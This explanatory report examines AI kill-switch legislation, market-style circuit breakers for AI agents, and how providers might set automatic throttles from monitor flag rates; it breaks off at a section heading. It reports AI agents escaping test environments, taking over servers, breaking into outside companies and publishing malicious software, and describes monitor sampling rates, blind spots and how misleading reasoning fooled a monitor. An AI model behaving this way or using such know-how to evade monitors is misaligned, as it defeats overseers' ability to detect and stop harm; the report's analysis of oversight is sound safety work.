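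Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) doubts that a switch would work when it was most needed. In its scenario, an AI system attacks the power grid after changing the passwords on its own servers and locking out the people in charge, so a switch that runs through those servers would be useless. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) does not oppose switches as such, but it argues that while blocking an account may be enough to stop a person misusing a commercial model, stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several organisations to act together. Officials would have to know where the incident started, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, and who controls that measure, but the draft sends its orders to only one company, the provider.

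Lieu replies to critics that kill switches are routine in factories, subways and jet skis, and that owners can erase a stolen iPhone remotely. These examples show that switches are common, but they don't really address the security objection. A thief who learns the owner's password can erase the phone too. People accept that risk because losing the phone's contents is usually better than letting a stranger read them. Anyone making a similar case for AI would have to compare the danger of a runaway model with the danger of a wrongful shutdown.

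A wrongful shutdown would do more harm as more services came to depend on AI. CyberScoop's article mentions banks, power grids and water systems. Under the draft, the Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but the section on emergency orders doesn't repeat this requirement. An order must be proportionate to the incident, but the Secretary doesn't have to weigh the harm the shutdown itself would cause or try the mildest measure first. Lieu, however, promises a shutdown "only when nothing less will do".

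Foreign customers also worry about depending on a switch that another country's government controls. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that, just before the bill appeared, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch". A published law with a right of appeal might reassure these customers more than an unexplained letter like the one in June, but only the company, not its users, could appeal.

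A CyberScoop article also argues that the bill gives CISA too much discretion, and that revenue and computing costs are poor measures of how dangerous an agent is. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) says of kill-switch proposals in general that it remains unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when. H.R. 9917 clearly gives the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. However, it lists a range of possible measures, and its definitions of when they apply are broad enough to cover many events that would not warrant a shutdown.

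The sponsors also deny that the bill would hold back the industry. Lieu told CNBC that it would not slow down model development, only require a way to stop a finished model that turned out to be dangerous. His office cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring companies to have a shutdown capability. The poll is good evidence that the requirement on companies is popular, but weaker evidence of support for the emergency power, because voters can want a shutdown capability without agreeing on who should be allowed to use it.

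### Switching off the building

In Britain, the debate has included a proposed amendment on shutting down data centres. Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. The quotation in that title refers to one argument against a national switch, which is that it would do nothing about systems built in the United States. A data centre that runs AI may also run hospital records and online shops, so shutting it down would stop much harmless work.

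*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley et al., 2026) concludes that no US official, federal or state, could lawfully and swiftly cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. Officials might not know where the system was running, the site might have backup power, and their legal authority is uncertain. Colgan and colleagues think current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. H.R. 9917 avoids part of this difficulty by requiring companies to build in advance the means to stop a system, but that works only while the company still controls the model.

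### The bill in December 2026

At the end of November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If that fails, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu's prospects would then be better than they were in July, because House Democrats, who will hold the majority, elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November.

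Congress also has to decide whether states can add their own AI rules. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan bill on advanced AI, would bar states from adding requirements on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lieu says he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further than federal rules. California's governor had already issued an executive order in September to advance the creation of an AI kill switch, so more than one government could eventually have the power to stop a provider's models.

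## Proposals for circuit breakers on large numbers of AI agents

The AI Kill Switch Act deals with a company whose model has gone wrong. Large numbers of AI agents could also do damage even if each works as its owner intended. In 1987, portfolio insurers each followed a sensible model, but together they sold more than the market could absorb. If AI agents did something similar, no provider would have a faulty agent to switch off. Researchers have proposed circuit breakers for this situation, and one pair has tested some in a simulated stock market.

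In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) note that Robinhood, a US retail broker, had reported more than 150,000 accounts traded by AI agents by September 2026. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech from June, Sarah Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

### Why agents move together

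Agents that share a model and a news feed tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. Of the 15 published designs for trading agents that Wang and Saxena examined, 12 ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 family and 14 read news, so one false headline would reach nearly all of them. Mixing models from different companies gives only limited protection. Wang and Saxena cite research on more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one set of tests. Larger and more accurate models shared more of their errors.

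Agents also react to what other agents do. One agent's sale lowers the price, and a second agent sells in response. Finding and isolating hacked agents can't stop this, because nobody has hacked the second agent. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) add in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that if agents copy one another more when conditions get worse, they start to move together even if they all run on different models. Both work at the US Federal Reserve but write in their own names.

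Hacked agents can also spread harm by passing malicious messages to other agents, and throttling could limit how many agents each message reaches. Suppose a message reaches *k* other agents, and each has a probability *p* of obeying it and passing it on. Each compromised agent then compromises *k × p* others on average, and the outbreak can keep going only if that number is above 1. Wang and Saxena take 10.7 percent as an upper estimate of *p* for Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model in one set of tests. If each message reaches five agents, the product is about 0.5, and the outbreak dies out. With ten agents it is 1.07, and one compromised agent has a 14 percent chance of starting a lasting outbreak. With 20 the chance is 85 percent. Halving the number of agents a message can reach therefore reduces the spread as much as halving the chance that each one obeys.

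### Tiers for a marketplace of agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the fullest description of tiers in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They think that AI able to do everything people routinely do might first appear as a network of less capable agents that buy each other's skills. They propose that these agents interact inside a controlled marketplace, connected to the internet and the financial system only through monitored gateways. Each agent would have a permanent identifier linked to a legal owner. The marketplace's operator, like a stock exchange, would have a single place through which every transaction passes.

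Automatic monitoring would look for problems such as a rapid rise in how often agents transact, one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources, and agents creating new tools at an unusual rate. The system would respond locally at first, by raising transaction costs or limiting request rates for the fastest agents or for one part of the market. The most severe tier would pause all non-essential agent activity. Any halt would automatically trigger an analysis of the anomaly, and full operation would resume only after somebody had classified it and, if necessary, contained it. This is closer to Nasdaq's kill switch, which stays on until the firm explains itself, than to a 15-minute market halt. A false alarm could therefore interrupt activity for as long as the investigation takes.

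Tomašev and colleagues also suggest raising transaction costs through a small tax on interactions between agents, modelled on proposed taxes to discourage very fast financial trading. At a tenth of a cent per message, an agent would pay 10 cents for the 100 messages it sent to book a trip, but $10,000 for 10 million messages sent to wear down the other side in a negotiation. Raising the tax during a surge would slow the heaviest users most and let everyone else carry on, although a rich enough owner could just pay it. Tomašev and colleagues concede that such taxes have risks and downsides.

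Stopping an agent is also more complicated than stopping trade in a share, because the agent may have handed parts of its job to other agents, which keep working after it stops. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the system to track every delegated task and to have a safe way of resuming work if a stop proves unwarranted. Somebody would also have to decide beforehand which activity counts as essential.

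They expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, for example by spreading out a burst of transactions. They would therefore keep the triggers hidden and change them over time, whereas stock exchanges publish theirs. If speed itself is the danger, a published limit still works when agents slow down to avoid it. Hiding the trigger matters more when speed is only a symptom of something else. Hidden triggers should also weaken any magnet effect, since nobody can rush to act before a threshold they can't see. But owners could not plan for a halt, and outsiders would struggle to tell a justified halt from an arbitrary one, as they did with the June order.

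Nobody has tested these tiers. Tomašev and colleagues say many of their measures still need to be developed in practice, and they give no numbers when describing the circuit breaker.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, helps show where a circuit breaker for AI agents could operate. It distinguishes three settings by how much governance the agents share. An insurer that processes claims with its own agents can stop all of them itself. Companies that put agents into a shared marketplace can agree on common rules, but no company can stop the others' agents on its own. The open internet has no central authority, and failures there appear at the scale of the whole population of agents.

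The DeepMind proposal fits the shared marketplace. On the open internet, somebody would first have to monitor the whole population of agents, which probably no organisation can do now. A model provider comes closest, but it doesn't see requests to its competitors' models. Reid and colleagues also warn that agents may coordinate through hidden messages, and that the volume of activity may overwhelm human overseers before they can step in.

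### How quickly a breaker has to notice

Nagaraj and Lee treat a circuit breaker as a problem of control under partial observation, in which the operator must act on an estimate of what is happening. Their model describes an agent's risk with a few numbers, which for a trading agent might be the size of its positions and how much it has borrowed. These numbers normally fluctuate at random around a usual level. If the agent goes wrong, perhaps because someone has slipped it malicious instructions, they begin to drift towards a limit.

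The operator can't see directly whether the agent has gone wrong. Monitors take noisy readings at intervals, and after each one the operator updates the probability that something is amiss. When the probability gets high enough, the operator throttles the agent, undoes its recent work or halts it. For this to succeed, the time needed to detect the fault and react must be shorter than the time the drift takes to reach the limit:

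detection time + reaction time < distance to the limit ÷ speed of the drift

The average detection time is

interval between readings × (½ + ln(1/*α*) ÷ *I*)

where *α* is the tolerated level of false alarms and *I* measures how much each reading reveals about the fault. The half is there because a fault begins, on average, midway between two readings.

In Nagaraj and Lee's example, a trading agent is 2 units from its borrowing limit and drifting towards it at 0.1 units a second, so it will reach the limit in 20 seconds. The monitors take a reading every 0.1 seconds, *α* is one in a thousand and *I* is 0.2. Detection then takes about 3.5 seconds and the reaction another 0.05. By then the agent has covered less than a fifth of the distance. If the monitors took a reading only every 30 seconds, detection would take more than 17 minutes. With the other numbers unchanged, the longest interval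 that would still stop the agent in time is a little under 0.6 seconds.

Under the formula, reducing false alarms also slows detection. Lowering *α* from one in a thousand to one in a million roughly doubles the detection time, to about 7 seconds. That is still fast enough to catch the agent in the example, but an agent drifting four times as fast would reach its limit in 5 seconds, before it was detected.

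Taking readings more often, or adding more monitors of the same kind, doesn't help if the monitors measure the wrong thing. For example, if they count a coding agent's destructive operations but don't record what those operations affect, an agent that switched from deleting scratch files to deleting a company's main code at the same rate would look normal.

Monitors can also share errors. If they all read the same activity log, one forged log makes all their readings wrong. The faulty price bands of June 2024 were a similar failure, since every exchange took its bands from the same source. If each reading has an error variance of 1 and the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging *N* monitors reduces the variance to 0.5 + 0.5/*N*. With five monitors the variance is 0.6, and it stays above 0.5 however many are added.

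A successful throttle keeps the agent's risk near the usual level, which hides the evidence that the agent is still misbehaving. Nagaraj and Lee therefore propose monitoring what the agent attempts, such as orders it drafts, before any control blocks them. Anyone deciding when to lift a throttle would need the same information.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Some harm happens in a single step, such as sending a payment or deleting a database. Nagaraj and Lee assume that these actions take no time and occur at random at an average rate *Λ*. The chance of at least one within a period *T* is then 1 − *e*^(−*ΛT*). If such an action occurs once every ten years on average, the chance in any one year is about 9.5 percent. The operator can lower this chance only by removing the agent's ability to take the action, not by adding monitors.

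The result depends mostly on the assumption that nothing the operator does while the agent is running can change the rate. This excludes the possibility of halting an agent that has begun to look suspicious before it does something permanent. Real incidents often give some warning. OpenAI's models took tens of thousands of actions on the way to Hugging Face's answer key, so a good monitor would have had many chances to notice. The result applies best to an agent that behaves normally until it makes a disastrous payment.

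Nagaraj and Lee point out that the result changes if the action takes time. A compulsory delay before a payment becomes final, a confirmation step or a commitment made in stages would each give a breaker time to stop the action. If monitors need 3.55 seconds to detect a fault and react, a ten-second hold on large transfers would usually leave time to cancel. They class such delays as prevention because someone has to build them in beforehand. The delays also hold up every legitimate transfer, so they make most sense for actions that are rare, large and hard to reverse.

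Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration and checked their formulas against computer simulations of the same model. The simulations confirm most of the algebra but don't measure how fast real agents drift or how much real monitors reveal. Nagaraj and Lee call estimating such quantities the central open problem.

### Four hundred agents in a simulated market

Wang and Saxena's experiment is the most direct test so far of stops on large numbers of AI agents. They first measured how three language models trade by giving GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same number of market situations, 108 each, three times and asking for one order each time. The model always held 300 shares. Some situations included an unsourced headline saying that the company was under SEC investigation.

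The headline made DeepSeek and Gemini sell every time and Luna sell 77 percent of the time. They nearly always sold their whole position. Without a headline, Luna never traded, while DeepSeek usually sold after a steep fall if it was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

Wang and Saxena then simulated a market in a single stock worth $100 a share, running each set-up 50 times for one simulated hour. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, using the probabilities measured for its model. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100. The researchers subjected the market to a fake headline, a sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or a sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes. The larger sale by itself caused a fall about as large as the flash crash of 2010.

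One of the two main controls freezes all new orders for ten minutes if the price drops unusually far within a minute. The other caps each agent's position and stops the agent from trading once it has lost 3 percent. Neither control uses the language model. The table gives the average maximum fall in price.

| Shock | No agents | 400 Luna agents | 400 DeepSeek agents | 400 Gemini agents | 400 agents of any one model, both controls |
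|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| Sale of 120,000 shares | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| Sale of 220,000 shares | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% | 9.2% |

Much of the damage comes from how fast the agents sell. The smaller sale, of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, lowers the price by only 2.6 percent. Four hundred agents together own the same number of shares, but after the headline they try to sell them within four minutes, each in a single order. The danger also rises abruptly with the number of agents. The headline caused a fall of at least 5 percent in 2 percent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92 percent with 200 and every run with 300.

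The freeze provided most of the protection after the headline. With the loss limits alone, 6 percent of those runs still crashed, because agents sold before they had lost anything. Limit up–limit down never paused trading in 300 headline runs, because the agents spread their sales over four minutes, which pulled down the five-minute average price that sets its band. It paused trading about twice per run during the largest sale, but DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall to 12.9 percent.

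The results depended heavily on what happened when an agent reached its loss limit. Wang and Saxena also tested a limit that sold the agent's shares instead of stopping it from trading. In 400 of 450 runs, the price fell by more than half because each round of forced sales pushed more agents past their limits. The order freeze could not prevent this because the forced sales bypassed it.

The freeze caused more false alarms with Gemini agents than with DeepSeek agents because Gemini traded more. In an hour with no shock, it stopped 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times on average and 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times. A looser threshold reduced these averages to 1.5 and 0.2 and still prevented the agents from adding much to any of the falls.

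Making the agents less alike gave limited protection against crashes. When each agent decided on its own schedule, every one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market after the headline in only 13 percent of runs, but 600 agents did so in 97 percent. Mixing the three models did not prevent the headline crash at all with 400 agents.

The simulation makes a freeze look better than it might in a real market. Its other traders know what the share is worth and always buy when it is cheap, while in 1987 and 2010 many buyers withdrew because they didn't know what shares were worth. The simulated agents know nothing about the freeze, so the experiment can't detect a magnet effect. An agent told that trading would soon stop might well sell sooner. The number of agents needed to cause a crash is for a thinly traded share. In a market five times as deep, a crash took 1,500 agents, still only about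 1 percent of the agent accounts Robinhood reported.

### Controls that read false information

Wang and Saxena warn that the information reaching a safety control may contain an attacker's instructions or false data. A loss limit that relies on the agent's summary of prices can fail for the same reason the agent does. In the simulation, the loss limits used the broker's prices, which the language model could not alter.

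They also tested a control that lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. When the control worked for all 400 agents, it stopped the fake headline completely. When it failed for half of them, perhaps because a second outlet had copied the first, the market crashed in 88 percent of runs. Checking who published a story would not be enough either. In a separate test, the models read real hoaxes that had come through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service, all of which might have passed such a check.

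Prices are harder to fake than headlines, but someone with enough shares could still deliberately push the price down far enough to trigger the freeze. They would need fewer shares when trading is light.

Few systems seem to have either of the two main controls. None of the 15 published designs could halt trading without waiting for the language model, and none of the seven with public code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. These are research prototypes, and brokers that connect them to a real market must still apply the SEC's market access rule. That rule would stop an agent from exceeding its credit limit, but it probably wouldn't stop 400 agents from each selling 300 shares they own.

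### A market-wide stop for faulty AI

Breeden said that financial stability now depends on whether the system as a whole can observe and contain what AI models do, as well as on whether firms use them well. She asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, but she did not propose a design. The Bank of England is experimenting with simulations, together with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, to learn which features of agents make them herd. She said the simulations could also be used to explore possible safeguards.

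Today's market-wide circuit breaker already stops AI agents along with everyone else, but only after the index has fallen 7 percent. A halt for AI agents alone could start earlier and let people keep trading, much as South Korea's sidecar halts only program trading. Exchanges would have to know which orders came from agents, and the halt would also stop agents that were buying. In Wang and Saxena's tests, when Gemini had just acquired its shares, it bought after some falls in up to two thirds of cases, so halting every agent could remove buyers when the market was short of them.

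## What could trigger an automatic throttle on an AI service

The US market-wide circuit breaker can work without anyone's judgement because the S&P 500 is public, changes within seconds and is hard for one trader to distort. AI providers have no equivalent measure, because one customer's harmful session leaves no trace in anyone else's, whereas a share price reflects the decisions of everyone trading the share. A provider that wants an automatic throttle has to build a measure from its own systems' records or from reports from other people.

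| Signal | How soon the provider knows | Who can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged actions per million sessions | Seconds if a monitor runs live, otherwise hours or days | The provider, or an auditor who can see its records | Monitors miss some harm and flag a lot of harmless work |
| Request rates and spending | Seconds | The provider, and each customer for its own account | They measure volume, not harm |
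| Confirmed incidents | Days to months | Victims, investigators and regulators | They come after the damage, and only if somebody looks |
| Reports from outside | Whenever somebody notices | Anyone who can reproduce the problem | Victims may notice nothing, and some reports are wrong |

### Flags from automatic monitors

A flag is a monitor's warning that an action looks suspicious. The monitor is usually a second AI model, which reads the actions of the model it monitors and often its chain of thought, the reasoning that model writes out before acting. A live monitor can block an action before it happens. An offline monitor reads the record afterwards, so it doesn't delay work but may warn too late.

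Monitors don't check all activity. The blog rud.is (2026) reproduces figures from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on the monitoring of the company's internal use of its models. One monitor checked all the outputs in a large category of agent work. Another, which also had access to the prompts, checked 25 percent of the important actions by common coding agents, 0.2 percent of other traffic involving tools, and 0.02 percent of the rest. After a further filter, about 50 cases a week reached a human reviewer.

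A monitor that reads a random sample of actions is more likely to sample part of a long attack than part of a short one. If it reads 0.2 percent of actions, it will probably miss a single bad action, but it has an 86 percent chance of reading at least one action from an attack that takes 1,000. It must then also recognise that action as part of an attack.

After finding that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking tests, Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have detected this. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library that programmers download from. An offline monitor flagged only about 1 percent of its actions because the model's written reasoning described the environment as a simulation. When researchers removed that reasoning and left only the prompts, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. If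 0.2 percent of actions are sampled, a monitor that flags 1 percent of the bad actions it checks has about a 2 percent chance of flagging a 1,000-action attack at least once, compared with 63 percent for a monitor that flags half.

A live monitor from Anthropic's coding product would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions in one incident, but only 7 percent of an internal research model's actions in another. Anthropic also has stricter classifiers for hacking, which would have flagged more than 40 percent of the steps in each incident they were tried on. The company doesn't use them in hacking tests because they would flag so much of the intended work. Anthropic says a newer live monitor reliably catches these incidents, but it built that monitor after discovering them.

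Even a good monitor produces far more flags than there are serious incidents. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet. The first scan flagged 9.2 million, and a closer check by Claude found the four incidents the company already knew about, or one per 2.3 million flagged transcripts, and nothing else as serious. A throttle therefore can't trigger on every flag, but it might be able to trigger on an unusual rise in their number.

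A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal setting that disabled both the filters and their records on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers, for eleven months ending in April 2026. When Anthropic later scanned the 133 million exchanges, it flagged 1,197 transcripts, about 95 percent of them from its own staff or from people deliberately testing the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. During those eleven months, an automatic throttle based on flags would have counted none from these platforms, even if misuse had occurred.

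### Volume, incidents and tips

Request rates and spending could trigger a throttle, since providers know both almost immediately and already limit them. These numbers are harder to dispute than a monitor's assessment because the customer pays for the usage. But a sudden rise may just mean that a customer has launched a popular product.

A rise in volume can still reveal something that people have missed. In the weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI ran hacking tests in which agents secretly took control of an internal software server. On 4 July 2026 the agents used the server so heavily that it stopped working. An alert the next day led staff to discover the takeover, more than a week after it had begun.

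Misuse at an ordinary pace is harder to detect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used a stolen customer key for about three weeks, and a political hacker who ran a campaign on stolen keys for a month. The activity appeared under the names of the keys' real owners, and the hacker's requests blended in with theirs. A spending limit for each customer would catch such misuse only if the thief spent noticeably more than the owner normally did.

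Confirmed incidents are the most convincing signal, but recent ones took a long time to confirm.

| Incident | Time before the developer noticed | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026 | About seven months | A second look through old test records |
| Other Claude models broke into three organisations' systems, starting in April 2026 | Up to about three months | A review after OpenAI disclosed its own incident |
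| Contractors used an Anthropic key for unauthorised work in spring 2026 | Several weeks | A tip from outside |
| OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 8 July 2026 and then broke into Hugging Face | 11 days | A security alert |

A throttle triggered by confirmed incidents would also penalize the companies that search hardest for them. Anthropic found its January incident only because it went back through records that its first search had missed. A company that never searched would have reported no incidents and kept its service at full speed. Confirmed incidents seem better suited to decisions about the next few months than to a throttle that has to act the same day.

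Outside reports can be much faster, if someone outside notices the problem. The Next Web reported that Anthropic contained the problem with the contractors' key within 90 minutes of the tip. Hugging Face publicly disclosed its break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. The operators of the public software library automatically removed Mythos 5's malicious package in less than an hour, long before Anthropic knew it existed.

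Victims can't be relied on to report an incident, because they may not notice it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three affected organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. Reports can also be mistaken, exaggerated or malicious. If any report could throttle a service automatically, a competitor could trigger a throttle by filing a false one. A report should probably trigger a quick investigation with a deadline, and a throttle only after someone has reproduced the problem.

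### An invented example

An automatic throttle could be triggered by flag rates, which are the closest thing a provider has to a stock price. Suppose a provider handles 50 million sessions a day and its monitors normally flag 4 in every million, or 200 a day and about 8.3 an hour (these figures are invented). The provider wants to slow all AI agents automatically if the number of flags in an hour gets too high.

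If the flags are independent of one another and their average rate is steady, the number in an hour follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly *k* flags is then

*e*^(−8.33) × 8.33^*k* ÷ *k*!

Adding this up for 20 or more flags gives a probability of about 0.00042 in any hour. With 8,760 hours in a year, a threshold of 20 would produce roughly four false alarms a year, and a threshold of 25 about one every fifty years.

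Suppose something goes wrong and flags arrive at five times the normal rate, or about 42 an hour. If the rise begins at the start of an hour, the count reaches 20 in about half an hour and 25 about seven minutes later. In this case, the higher threshold seems worth the short delay.

The 25-flag threshold looks worse if the rate only doubles, because an hour then has a 3 percent chance of reaching 25 flags, compared with a 24 percent chance of reaching 20.

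| | Threshold of 20 | Threshold of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | About 4 a year | About 1 in 50 years |
| Average time to reach the threshold after a fivefold rise | 29 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Average time to trigger after a doubling | About 4 hours | About 30 hours |

The choice depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Noticing a doubling a day sooner is worth four false alarms a year if the throttle only makes agents wait a little longer between requests, but not if it stops hospitals' software from working.

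The figures so far assume that the provider counts each clock hour separately. That makes little sense in practice, because 15 flags just before noon and 15 just after would never trigger anything. A provider would more likely keep a running count of flags from the last 60 minutes. With a threshold of 20, this detects a fivefold rise in about 21 minutes, but it also causes more false alarms, because a random cluster of flags can reach the threshold in any 60-minute period. By a standard approximation, false alarms rise from about four a year to about 26 with a threshold of 20, and from one in fifty years to one in about four years with a threshold of 25.

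Sampling slows detection. If the monitors read only 5 percent of sessions, the normal rate is 0.42 flags an hour, and the provider might set the threshold at 4 flags in a clock hour. That threshold would produce about eight false alarms a year and take around six hours to catch the fivefold rise that full monitoring caught in half an hour.

### What breaks the calculation

Real flags are not independent, because one agent that keeps retrying can produce many of them. When Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's attack with its live monitor switched on, the model often responded to a block by trying something similar, and the monitor blocked it again.

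Suppose the flags in the example arrive in groups of five. The average is still 8.3 an hour, but four groups in an hour now make 20 flags. That would happen about 770 times a year, or twice a day, instead of four times. Even the threshold of 25 would cause about 240 false alarms a year. The provider could count each account only once an hour, but one customer may run thousands of agents, and a single faulty instruction or false news story could affect many customers at once. The provider would do better to set the threshold from its own past records, including bursts, than from a Poisson formula.

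The normal rate of flags will also change. If the number of sessions doubles, 20 flags an hour will become common, much as a 250-point fall in the Dow did in the 1990s. Measuring flags per million sessions corrects for growth in sessions, but not for changes to the monitor. If an update makes the monitor twice as sensitive, the throttle will trigger about six times a day even though users' behavior hasn't changed.

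A lower limit on the number of flags would help detect broken monitors. In the example, an hour without any flags should happen only about twice a year, and two in a row almost never, so a lack of flags should also alert the staff. The provider would have to check each part of the service separately, because the total number of flags would have hidden the failure on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

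The worst weakness of a count is that it gives every flag the same weight. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network in a single session might add one flag to the usual eight, and a total of nine would not be unusual. The four incidents that Anthropic found involved only seven test runs, spread over months, so no threshold on the total would have detected them.

A few kinds of action need an automatic response the first time they are detected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a live monitor, built after the July discoveries, that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is practical because a false alarm stops only one task, not the whole service. A rise in the total flag rate is better evidence of a widespread problem, such as a new jailbreak that many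 people are using.

### Letting a rule decide, or a person

On 27 June 2026, a security tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test whose agents were using the software server to pass messages to each other. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before and kept using it for another week.

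The decision looks poor now, but it was natural for a test whose purpose was hacking. People deciding whether to stop something know what they will lose by stopping but can only guess what stopping will prevent. They also see many false alarms. In separate work, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives.

An automatic trigger acts without this hesitation and at any hour. It also avoids the suspicion of hidden motives that surrounded the June order, as long as an auditor can check the numbers.

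But an automatic trigger will act even on wrong data, as when faulty price bands halted trading in healthy shares in June 2024. It can also fail more gradually if the provider raises the threshold after each false alarm, until the threshold is as useless as Merrill Lynch's order limits were.

OpenAI has since adopted a compromise in which its most serious alerts page staff day or night. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. People still decide, but they are now expected to pause when in doubt, whereas in June the test continued. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

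These procedures cover OpenAI's own research and tests, where a mistaken pause delays some researchers by a few hours. Half an hour of doubt would be a weak reason to slow a service for hundreds of millions of people. It might justify a mild restriction on agents alone, especially one that ended automatically unless somebody renewed it.

### What to publish

The benefit of hiding a threshold, as Tomašev and colleagues propose, depends on what it measures. If it applies to a single account, an owner who knows the threshold can keep count and stay just below it. Knowing a threshold on the whole service's flags is much less useful, because no user knows how many flags everybody else is causing. A user who wants to avoid adding to the total has to evade the monitors. Knowing that the limit is 20 doesn't help with that, but knowing what the monitors look for and which traffic they skip would,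 so those details deserve more protection than the number. Anthropic seems to have made a similar distinction. In its public risk report, it gives the sampling rates and admits that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, but rud.is notes that only the unredacted version explains them.

If the threshold is public, someone could trigger the throttle on purpose. In the example, a dozen extra flags in an average hour would slow every agent on the service. Counting each account only once or ignoring new accounts would make this harder.

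A provider can publish its threshold without causing a magnet effect if it keeps the current count private. It could publish the threshold in advance and the hourly counts a month later. Customers would know what to plan for, and outsiders could check whether the provider had followed its rule.

An independent party would still have to verify the counts, since a provider can lower its flag rate by making its monitors less sensitive. Outsiders now depend largely on what companies choose to tell them. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress had to ask Anthropic a second time whether anybody had seen unusual network traffic in its tests before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the logs. But METR, an independent evaluator, had access to internal models and non-public information when it studied monitoring at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI,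 according to its *Progress Report* (2026). An auditor with similar access could also run staged attacks and report how many the monitors caught.

### When to lift the restriction

The level for lifting a restriction should be lower than the level for imposing it, so that the restriction doesn't repeatedly switch on and off when the measurement hovers around a single level. Heating thermostats use a similar gap between their on and off temperatures to keep the boiler from starting and stopping all day.

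Suppose the provider in the example throttles agents when flags reach 20 an hour and lifts the throttle as soon as the count falls below 20. If a new kind of misuse keeps the average at 20, the count will fall below 20 in about half of all hours by chance, so the throttle would switch on and off many times a day. Customers couldn't plan around it, and the misuse would resume at full speed whenever the throttle lifted.

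Suppose the provider lifts the throttle only after three consecutive hours with 12 or fewer flags in each. If the average is still 20 flags an hour, any given three hours have about a 1 in 17,000 chance of passing this test. If the alarm was false and the average is really 8.3, a single hour passes 92 percent of the time, and the throttle ends after about three and a half hours on average. The drawback of the lower level is that this delay makes each false alarm more disruptive.

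The throttle also lowers the count of flags by reducing the number of sessions. Suppose flags have risen fivefold, to 42 an hour, and the throttle cuts sessions by 60 percent. The count falls to about 17, which is below the level for imposing the throttle, even though the average session is as dangerous as before. If the level for lifting the throttle were 12, it would stay on. But if the throttle cut sessions by 80 percent, the count would fall to the normal 8.3, and the provider would lift the restriction while the problem continued. The provider should therefore decide when to lift the throttle based on flags per million sessions, which would still be five times the usual rate.

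A low flag rate is not enough to justify lifting a restriction that began with one serious act, because the rate may never have risen. Staff then have to find the cause, and even that may not be enough. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI took the compromised server offline, withdrew the agents' logins and blocked the flaw they had used. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet through a different flaw in the same software.

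## Which tiers, pauses and stopping duties could carry over to AI

Besides choosing a trigger, somebody has to decide beforehand how much to restrict, for how long and for whom. Exchanges publish all of this in advance. AI providers could do the same, but they can't copy all of the exchanges' rules. Some of those rules work only because a falling market mostly needs buyers, who may return if trading pauses.

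### Stopping one agent or all of them

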